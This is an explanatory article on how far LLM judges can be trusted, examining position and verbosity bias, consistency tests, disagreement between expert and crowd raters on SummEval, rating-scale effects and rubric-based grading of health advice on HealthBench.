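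Judging each pair in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties prevents either model from gaining an advantage from its position. This doubles the number of calls, and it cannot show which answer the judge prefers when its verdicts conflict. A judge with a flip rate of 53% gives a usable preference on fewer than half the pairs.

### Verbosity bias

Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. The cleanest test adds length without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, so that each point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. A later padding test in *Justice or Prejudice?* found that some judges favoured longer answers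 and others disfavoured excessively long ones.

Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They suggest that evaluators no longer need to treat verbosity bias as a priority under standard pairwise prompts, but note that they used only one prompt and one measure of length.

The correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. If good answers on MT-Bench tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. Chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in a sample of 2,391 comparisons, yet 18 of the 21 values are below 0.005. This may reflect how the researchers coded the verdicts more than any property of the judges. The padding test would settle whether verbosity bias has disappeared, and it needs no human labels. Until someone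 runs it on current models, the evidence that the bias has disappeared is weak.

### How a judge can be reliable and biased

Of the 21 judges, the two with the highest position bias were also almost perfectly consistent when they judged the same item repeatedly. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, and 99.5% of its verdicts matched its majority verdict on the same item. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 99.4%.

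A judge can have both position bias and high test-retest reliability, because a test-retest measurement shows it the same input each time. If a slight preference for one position decides a close comparison once, it will decide it the same way again. A program that always picked the first answer would have perfect reliability. Norman and colleagues also ran every judge at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word at each step, which removes most of the randomness that repetition could reveal. The bias shows only when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the answers.

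Reliability was a poor indicator of accuracy in the rest of the group too. Qwen had the third-lowest kappa among the 21 judges on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.888, but the fifth-highest kappa on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues turn these findings into a minimum protocol for anyone who wants to use an LLM judge:

- Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside any percent agreement, and treat it as the main result.
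- Show every pair in both orders and measure position bias.
- Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without letting the system reuse stored responses.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
- If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks take little effort and would flag a judge like Qwen. But if the published bias values are twice what the definition implies, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash would both pass the 0.10 threshold. The protocol also doesn't require researchers to calculate percent agreement and kappa on the same comparisons, with a stated rule for ties, or to report how well the human raters agree with one another. The MT-Bench results show that both steps are necessary.

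### When two answers are almost equally good

A judge's verdicts can also be checked against one another, without human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. The first measure is the share of pairs on which reversing the order fails to reverse the verdict. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For instance, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits until at least one of those preferences changes.

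In SAGE's easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In its hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. The table gives the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts.

| | Answers from six models | Six answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
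| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human raters (a different person for each order) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general-purpose models, but its inconsistency more than tripled. The second measure also rose, from 1.1 to 4.1 verdicts per question. When the researchers had another model write the answers for the hard version, the judge they retested was just as inconsistent, so the difficulty doesn't come from one model's writing style.

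Consistency was a reasonable guide to accuracy when comparing models. Judges that contradicted themselves more often also made more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.89. But an individual judge can be consistent without being accurate. A program that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on both of SAGE's measures.

Feng and colleagues think judges partly reinvent their criteria for each pair. When they had a judge first write a rubric for each question and then apply it to all 15 pairs, inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1%. Combining the verdicts of several models helped a little, but having copies of one model debate mostly made the results worse.

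Feng and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students to judge a sample of 50 questions, and conclude from the results that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. They gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody would remember their earlier choice. The 33.2% therefore measures how often two people disagreed, while Gemini's 25.0% measures how often the model disagreed with itself, so comparing them doesn't show that the model was more consistent than a person. On the hard pairs, two people agreed 66.8% of the time, almost the same as among the MT-Bench labelers. This shows that one person's verdict on a close pair is noisy, which is a good reason to collect several.

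In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B gave contradictory verdicts on 15.2% of small sets of answers. Most of these contradictions involved ties, with the model calling A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. This pattern can be rational, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The model's ratings from 1 to 5 also conflicted with its own direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs, partly because a five-point scale gives many unequal answers the same number. Wang and colleagues reduced these rates to 4.4% and 14.9% by using the probabilities the model assigned to each possible verdict or score instead of only its final choice.

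LLM judges were already less consistent in 2023 when the two answers were close in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found the same pattern when it grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their scores, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a general feature of position bias. In Zheng and colleagues' data, agreement with people averaged 85% overall, but it rose from 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal, even with ties dropped.

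Developers now mostly want to compare models that are nearly equal, so the 70% is the more relevant figure. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 55% of decided comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time whichever model they prefer. The judge will choose X in 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 of the comparisons, or 52%, so X's margin above 50% shrinks from five points to two. Reducing the margin of error to that size takes about 2,400 independent comparisons instead of about 380.

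More questions won't help if the judge's errors also favour one of the models. If a bias toward Y's style moves the result by three points, Y will come out ahead.

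## News summaries: one judge compared with two groups of people

The MT-Bench studies compared each judge with one group of people, mostly graduate students. Another group might have voted differently, and checking this requires labels from more than one group. In SummEval, a collection of news summaries, two groups rated the same texts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with both groups and found moderate agreement with one and almost none with the other.

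### Three experts and five crowdworkers

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from each of 16 systems, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Three experts with a background in summarization research rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether the individual sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content). Five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, also rated each summary under the same instructions.

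Average scores for three summaries of one story, about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, show how differently the two groups rated.

| Summary | Consistency (experts / crowd) | Fluency (experts / crowd) |
|---|---|---|
| A clean account | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 |
| Has the incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 |
| Ends a sentence with "camera camera camera" | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 |

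The experts took marks off for the specific fault, while the crowd's scores hardly changed. Across the whole collection, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two groups' average scores, and they used only the expert ratings from then on.

Narayanan's main judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its score for a summary was the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit.

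| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts' mean | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowd's mean | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts' mean and crowd's mean | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One expert and the other two | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A developer who validated this judge against the crowd would reject it, but one who validated it against the experts would probably consider it usable, though worse than an expert on everything except relevance.

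### Could the judge or the noise be at fault?

The experts' average predicts the crowd no better than the judge does (third row of the table), so the judge's weakness probably doesn't explain its low correlation with the crowd. Larger judges didn't predict the crowd better either. Narayanan ran six models of the same family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. As size increased, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

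Noise in the crowd ratings explains little of the low correlation. One worker's scores correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the five-person average has a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83. At that reliability, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.91. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling, a common correction for noisy labels, raises it from 0.030 to 0.033.

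In other cases, low reliability would have been a warning. In *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people check long summaries, crowdworkers spotted planted errors with 62% accuracy, and their agreement was only 0.15 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.71, so anyone choosing by agreement alone would have picked the right group. On SummEval, the same approach would at first have picked the wrong group, since the crowd's alpha was 0.49 and the experts' was 0.41. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores. The high expert figures in the table come from after that round, so they overstate how well three independent experts would agree.

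Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which a worker forms one overall impression and gives all four qualities similar scores. The crowd's four scores do correlate with each other somewhat more than the experts' do (0.54 on average, against 0.44). But if this were the only cause of the disagreement between the two groups, their overall impressions should match, and these correlate at only 0.07.

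### Which system wrote the summary

Researchers usually collect such ratings to find out which system writes better summaries. Narayanan therefore measured how much of the variation in the scores depends on the system, using a statistic called eta squared:

η² = variation between the group averages / total variation

Suppose systems A and B each summarise two articles. If both summaries of the first article get a 4 and both summaries of the second get a 2, η² is 1 when the scores are grouped by article and 0 when they are grouped by system. The ratings are identical within each article, but they don't show whether A is better than B. With real data, η² never quite reaches zero because group averages differ a little by chance. Narayanan therefore shuffled the scores to see how large η² would be if the grouping didn't matter.

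| Share of variance explained | By system | By article |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowd | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's scores depend on the article but not detectably on the system. Ranking the 16 systems by crowd average would therefore give a close to random order, so a judge's agreement with this crowd doesn't show whether the judge can rank systems. Checking whether scores depend on the system takes little effort and doesn't require a second panel.

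A high η² does not guarantee good judgments, though. The judge separates the systems more sharply than the experts do, which could mean that its scores contain less noise or that they favor certain systems' styles. Removing the effect of length lowers the judge's average η² only from 0.395 to 0.369, even though some systems write much longer summaries than others and the judge's scores correlate with length. The effects of other stylistic differences have not been tested.

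Much of the agreement among the crowd workers is also unexplained. If reliability is about 0.83, then the workers share 83% of the variance in their average scores. Articles account for at most 16% and systems for about 1%. Roughly two thirds must therefore come from something the workers agreed on about individual summaries, yet it has almost no relation to the experts' scores, the judge's scores or the length of the text. It is hard to think what that could be, but a clerical error would fit. If someone had attached each set of five crowd scores to the wrong summary of the right article, the workers would still agree with one another and the article would still matter, but every link with the system would vanish. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published alphas, but this would not reveal such an error, because the alphas are the same whichever summary the scores belong to. This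 is speculation, and the palace example counts slightly against it, since the crowd did give the "camera camera camera" summary its lowest fluency score. Fabbri and colleagues saw the near-zero correlation in 2020, so any such mistake would have to date from then or earlier. Asking a few new people to rate a hundred of the summaries would settle whether it happened.

Even if the data are sound, the cause of the split is unknown. The experts differed from the crowd in training, but they also had a second round that the crowd did not, so the result doesn't show that crowdworkers are worse raters. Narayanan adds that it doesn't show the experts are right.

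The comparison also uses only one dataset, one family of models from 2024 and one prompt. Narayanan audited 13 datasets that researchers use to validate judges and found only SummEval suitable, because most of the others merge their raters into one group or don't have two groups rate the same items. The closest precedent is a 2021 machine translation study by Freitag and colleagues, which found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems substantially differently.

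### Newer judges and what their scores leave out

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, ran two newer open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on the same 1,600 summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both agreed with the experts far better than the crowd did, so the gap between the panels is not peculiar to the older Qwen family. (It is still the same dataset, and any error in it would affect both studies.)

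On fluency, both judges had negative alphas against the experts, at −0.38 for Gemma and −0.19 for Qwen. Their unrounded scores still had positive rank correlations with the experts' scores, at 0.25 and 0.30. The alphas were negative because the judges usually scored lower than the experts, whose median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and alpha counts a constant shift as disagreement. The prompt may be partly responsible for the lower scores, since it told the judges to look for capitalization errors and the summaries are all in lower case. The experts had the same definition but evidently didn't mark down every summary for being in lower case.

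Haldar and colleagues then examined the judges' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it reads a prompt. They recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the judge gives its score. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert these into a small number of active "features", and picked out the few dozen that were active more often on either good or bad summaries. They then fitted a probe, a simple regression that predicts the experts' median rating from those features. They used 1,280 summaries to fit the probe and the other 320 to test it.

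The probe agreed with the experts better than the judge's own score did in seven of eight cases. This comparison favors the probe, which was trained on 1,280 expert ratings, while the judge's score used none. The researchers therefore also tried three other ways of turning the judge's output probabilities into a score, two of which were trained on the same ratings. The middle column gives the best result among these three scores and the original.

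| Alpha with experts (Gemma 3 / Qwen 3.5) | Reported score | Best use of the output | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 / −0.11 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.59 |

On fluency, fitting the output to the experts' scale removes most of the gap and leaves about 0.2, so the judges had mainly put their scores in the wrong place on that scale. The relevance differences are within the noise. That leaves five of the eight cases in which the activations clearly contained information about quality that the output did not.

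One weakness is that the same articles and systems appear in both the training and the test summaries. Because the experts' scores depend so much on the system, a probe could do fairly well by recognising which system wrote a text. Haldar and colleagues tested simple surface features, such as sentence length and repeated words, and these predicted almost nothing (an alpha of 0.14 at best), but holding out whole systems would be a stronger test. The results also don't show that the judge uses the information the probe detects when it picks a score. And because the probe learns to predict these three experts, its scores reflect their particular judgements.

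A judge's poor agreement with people can have quite different causes. If the model can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one, the judge needs a better model. If it can, but its scores reflect the difference badly, some expert ratings and a simple correction may be enough.

### The rating scale

The scale is one source of such misplacement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items were drawn equally from six benchmarks, including SummEval and MT-Bench. Everyone could use fractions, so a finer scale didn't allow finer distinctions. Li and colleagues computed the intraclass correlation between the people's average and the models' average, using the version that counts a difference in strictness as error.

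Changing a rating scale can change how closely raters agree, because they attach meanings to particular numbers. Suppose people and a judge both give three summaries 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, which is perfect agreement. On a ten-point scale, the people double their scores to 4, 6 and 8, but the judge treats the numbers like school marks, where anything below 6 is a fail, and gives 6, 7 and 8. The order is unchanged and the ordinary correlation is still 1, but the intraclass correlation drops to 0.71.

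| Intraclass correlation, people and models | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SummEval | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| MT-Bench | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Li and colleagues recommend a 0 to 5 scale, which did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The evidence for that scale is thin. Each benchmark contributes only 25 items, and a correlation of 0.58 on 25 items has a rough 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.79. Using the same items on every scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests, but not precise enough to identify the best scale on any single benchmark. The overall drop on the ten-point scale also came largely from the six men among the twelve raters. Their agreement with the models fell from 0.84 to 0.75, and they agreed less among themselves too, while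 the six women's agreement with the models fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. A few raters with an unusual idea of what 7 out of 10 means could produce much of that drop.

The finding that rating scales are not interchangeable is better supported, because it is based on every item in the benchmarks and doesn't depend on human raters. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across scales. On STS-B, agreement between the same model's scores on different scales was around 0.94. On SummEval, agreement between a model's 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scores was 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.59 for Mistral 7B. Judge scores from studies that use different scales may therefore not be comparable, even after conversion.

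The choice of items matters more than the choice of scale. The average distance between people and models was a tenth of the scale on both SummEval and STS-B, yet the intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.91. News summaries differ less in quality than sentence pairs differ in similarity, which lowers the intraclass correlation. Pooling six benchmarks widens the spread further, so the 0.85 for all 150 items doesn't describe agreement on any of the open-ended tasks. The models' agreement with one another also depends on the items. The reliability of the six-model average was 0.94 on the pooled items and 0.57 on the summaries. The average of twelve people's ratings had a reliability of 0.93 on the summaries, and by the Spearman-Brown formula it would be about 0.87 for six people.

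Those twelve students were not summarization researchers, but they agreed moderately with the models about SummEval's texts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the original crowd workers were unusual for non-specialists.

### When more than one rating is defensible

A rater who takes the definition literally should mark down SummEval's lower-case summaries for capitalization, while a rater who sees the lower case as a quirk of the dataset should ignore it. Both readings are reasonable, and a better scale can't settle which one to use. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and argue that the usual way of collecting ratings hides it.

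Raters usually make a forced choice, in which they must select one answer. They can instead give a response set, in which they select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic. Forty consider only "no" reasonable, 20 consider only "yes" reasonable, and 40 consider both reasonable but say "no" when forced to choose. Two judges each label the same comment 100 times.

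| | Only "no" | Only "yes" | Either | "Yes" when forced | "Yes" in response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (say "no" in doubt) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 60% |
| Judge A (says "yes" in doubt) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B (never in doubt) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

Judge A interprets the comment exactly as people do. But under forced choice, Judge A's majority answer is "yes" and people's is "no", so Judge A counts as wrong, while Judge B matches people perfectly. A website that wants to hide comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic needs Judge A, but the standard validation would lead it to choose Judge B.

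More forced-choice data won't fix this. If 20% of answers are "yes", the raters might all be certain or mostly in doubt, and the data would look the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even with error-free raters, the response sets can be recovered from single answers only if the task has a separate option for every combination of answers a rater might find reasonable, for instance "maybe" for people who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. The problem also limits Elangovan and colleagues' approach of sorting items by how far annotators agreed. If every annotator is in doubt about a comment but answers "no", the comment is sorted with the unanimous items.

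Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The size of the effect depends on how unsure raters were when they had to give a single answer, which most datasets don't record. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows that this uncertainty can change which judge is best. It used an existing set of online comments whose raters could answer "very toxic", "toxic", or an option that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say". The researchers had to assume what share of the raters who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic". With a share of zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges, making the same decisions as people on 61% of comments, while Mistral Small matched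 them on 6%. With a share of 40%, Mistral Small matched people on every comment and Claude on 42%. The standard measure picked Claude in both cases.

Such extreme swings come from an assumption that nobody tested on these comments, so they show a possible error more than a typical one. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues also found that with only one human rating per item, the decision to allow or block an output differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any change in the measure of agreement. One rating per item on a task with a "maybe" option did as well as three on a task without it.

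## Health advice: model graders and clinicians

Few readers can tell whether advice about a drug is safe, so an LLM judge of health advice has to agree with clinicians. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases and found 134 studies up to February 2026 that had used an LLM judge on a healthcare task. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from 2026.

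### Agreement across the healthcare studies

Li and colleagues compared results on three measures of agreement with experts, each taken from a small group of studies.

| | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The paper's discussion gives the top of the kappa range as 0.93, but the highest of the ten results is 0.88. The range also leaves out a much lower figure that the researchers mention in passing. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

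The medians come from different groups of studies, so they don't describe one typical judge. On a pass-or-fail task with evenly split verdicts, 83% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.66, and skewed verdicts lower it further. One study that reported both measures had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. The studies that published kappas probably had easier tasks or better judges than those that published percent agreement. Li and colleagues decline to pool the results because the tasks, judges, rubrics and validation methods all differ. Many of the judges are also old. GPT-4o was the most common, appearing in 34 of the 134 studies.

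Even within one study, measured agreement can depend on which expert verdict counts as correct. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and consultations. GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert on 83% of the pairs, but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

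The 83% is high mainly because it is easy to match at least one of the four experts. There were three possible verdicts (first summary, second summary or tie), and all four experts agreed on only 19.2% of the pairs. A random guess has a one-in-three chance of matching a unanimous panel, but at least a two-in-three chance of matching someone on a divided one. Guessing would therefore match at least one expert on 60% of the pairs (0.192 × 1/3 + 0.808 × 2/3), and on more if some panels used all three verdicts.

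The 51% is also less impressive than it seems, because a program that always answered "tie" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4 overall, and at least as well on three of the five datasets. The experts' combined verdict was a tie on 48.5% of the pairs, partly because an even split counted as a tie. Yet GPT-4 rarely contradicted the experts outright. It matched none of the four experts on 42 pairs, but it called 35 of those a tie. It preferred a summary that no expert preferred on only seven pairs.

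The average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the dataset. Asking which summary was better overall evidently gave these experts little shared basis for judgment. Rubrics are meant to fix this by replacing the overall question with many narrow ones.

### How OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader

HealthBench (2025) is the best-known health benchmark of this kind. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to its forum notice *Introducing HealthBench*. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a good response should contain, and down to minus 10 if it describes an error or a safety risk.

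A grader model checks the response against one criterion at a time. The score is the total points for the criteria the response meets, divided by the most points it could have earned. This is the formula given in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of the benchmark for Japan. On a rubric worth 20 points, a response that earns 9 and 5 points but loses 8 for a dangerous suggestion scores 6/20, or 30%.

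OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) later reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Most cases (94%) have verdicts from exactly two physicians.

The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that passed everything would agree with 77% of their verdicts. OpenAI used macro F1, which does not reward passing everything. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses the same measure and explains the calculation. F1 for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician also gave with the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro F1 is the average of F1 for "met" and F1 for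 "not met". A grader that passes everything gets 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

As graders, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, reached 0.698. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, compared each physician with the others who had graded the same case and found a macro F1 of 0.672. The comparison is fair because all three figures measure agreement with individual physicians. Both models scored slightly above the average physician. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation.

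Matching the average physician is a modest achievement, because the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. If each marks 77% of criteria as met, two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so agreement on 77.5% gives a kappa of about 0.37. Agreement this low isn't unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which clinicians reached a kappa of 0.28 on major depression, and a study in which pathologists' agreement fell to 48% on borderline breast biopsies.

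Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness account for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes differences in quality that both physicians noticed, because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of this remainder as disagreement about particular cases and conclude that the ceiling on agreement is largely structural, which overstates the disagreement. Judging by the kappa of 0.37, roughly 60% of the variance is real disagreement.

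Two graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma 4 31B to grade OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already scored with GPT-4.1. Gemma's scores were 6.4 points lower on HealthBench Consensus, a subset of HealthBench. They were higher on the full benchmark and on a subset of hard conversations, even though OpenAI had let the model reason for longer in its own run. Because the differences go in both directions, no single correction can make the two sets of scores comparable.

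One possible reason is that OpenAI's check used only the 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. It did not test how well GPT-4.1 applies the criteria that physicians wrote for individual cases.

### Faults in the rubrics

Hisada and colleagues did test case-specific criteria. They adapted 79 consultations with 1,022 criteria to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently graded a response to nearly every consultation, and a group that included physicians then settled their disagreements. All nine grader setups agreed with the settled verdicts better than the two physicians agreed with each other. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, had a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.51 between the physicians.

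This comparison favours the graders, because a final verdict is easier to match than a single physician's. The physicians' own match with the final verdicts can be estimated from how often they agreed with each other, which was on 75.6% of the criteria they both graded. On the other 24.4%, one of them must have matched the final verdict, since there were only two options. If the verdicts they agreed on became final, the average physician matched the final verdicts on 75.6% plus half of 24.4%, or 88%. A kappa of 0.70 corresponds to about 85% agreement here. This estimate favours the physicians, because their own verdicts helped determine the final ones. The best grader was therefore probably close to a typical physician, and the evidence doesn't show that it was better.

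A grader can follow a rubric faithfully and still produce a bad score if the rubric is wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed during quality control came from the original HealthBench, not from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication.

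Other criteria were right only for the country where the case originated. In a consultation about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The case came from Brazil, and the translated rubric still required a Brazilian emergency number, so the response scored 0.51. The same response scored 0.84 with the adapted rubric. Of 54 responses, three from each of 18 models, none met the translated criterion and 48 met the adapted one.

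Agreement statistics can't detect this kind of error, because a physician who applied the translated criterion literally would also have failed all 54 responses. Rankings barely reveal it either, since the order of the 18 models was similar under the translated and adapted rubrics (Kendall's tau of 0.82). Yet rewording a criterion changed 17.7% of verdicts on identical responses, compared with 7.3% for regrading unchanged criteria.

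### Does HealthBench still separate models?

HealthBench's Consensus subset left little room for improvement soon after its release. In 2025, OpenAI reported results for seven of its models, six of which scored between 88.7% and 92.8% on this subset. The full benchmark separated the same models well, with scores from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3. On the hard subset, scores ranged from zero to 31.6%.

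In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians instead of patients. *MDIA* (2026), a study of a diagnostic system, reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 conversations from 15,079. About a third come from sessions in which physicians deliberately looked for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership).

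| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the physicians answered questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and internet access. Their low score may partly reflect the rubrics, which give no points for what a busy clinician leaves out because a colleague already knows it. Because longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, the benchmark's scoring adjusts for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health benchmarks, reports the adjusted scores.

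The benchmark still separates strong models from weaker ones, but the differences at the top have become small. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score just above 60%. Similarly, the 18 models tested on the Japanese version score from 0.285 to 0.627, but the best two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, are only 0.014 apart on 79 cases.

The highest achievable score is unknown, so scores around 60% may leave less room for improvement than they seem to. A rubric that rewards and penalises the same advice makes full marks impossible. If the successor's rubrics contain contradictions like those in the original, scores could stop rising well below 100%.

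### Dietitians and psychologists in 2024

Without a rubric, an LLM judge has to work out the clinical priorities itself. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 in this role with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for each field, on topics such as food allergies or depression, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. The experts chose the better answer overall, compared the answers on two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate, and explained their choices. GPT-4 did the same.

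| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 64% | 60% |

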